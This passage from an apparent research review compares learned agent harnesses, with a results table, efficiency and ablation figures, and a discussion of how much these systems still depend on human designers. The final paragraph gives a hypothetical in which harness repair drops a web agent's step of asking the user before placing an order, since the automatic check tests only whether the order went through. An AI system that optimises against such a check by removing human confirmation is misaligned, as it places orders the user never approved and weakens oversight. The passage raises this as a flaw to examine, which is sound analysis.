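| gpt-oss-120b | 30.0% | 26.3 | 45.3% | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.7% | 22.3 | 44.7% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 37.8 | 45.3% | 5.4 |

With only 50 test tasks, each success rate for the learned harness is uncertain by about 13 percentage points. Even so, a model with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 120 billion, which suggests that success depended mostly on the code. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent has to find and combine evidence from documents, the learned harness succeeded 49.3% of the time with the largest model and 29.3% with the smallest, so the choice of model still mattered.

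Here better structure replaced computation once the harness was finished. It made 76% to 92% fewer model calls than the other agent across the two benchmarks. Those figures exclude the computation used to train the harness, so the overall saving depends on how often someone uses it. Part of the gain may also come from a stronger model's knowledge. In the experiments that removed one component at a time, GPT-5.6-terra rewrote the code and the far less capable gpt-oss-20b ran it. The restrictions on editing mattered in those experiments. Success fell from 36% to 18% without the limits on which functions to change, and to 22% without the separate test, though each figure comes from a single run.

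All of these systems still need a designer. AgentSwift needs human-designed agents to start from, and its designer decides in advance that an agent consists of a workflow, memory, tools and planning. For ReCreate and Growing Harness, the designer supplies the tools, a collection of practice tasks and an automatic check for success. That check also determines which steps can be dropped from the harness. Suppose a web agent should ask the user before placing an order, but the check tests only whether the order went through. A repair that removes the question would pass every test, and the code would no longer ask it in any later task.
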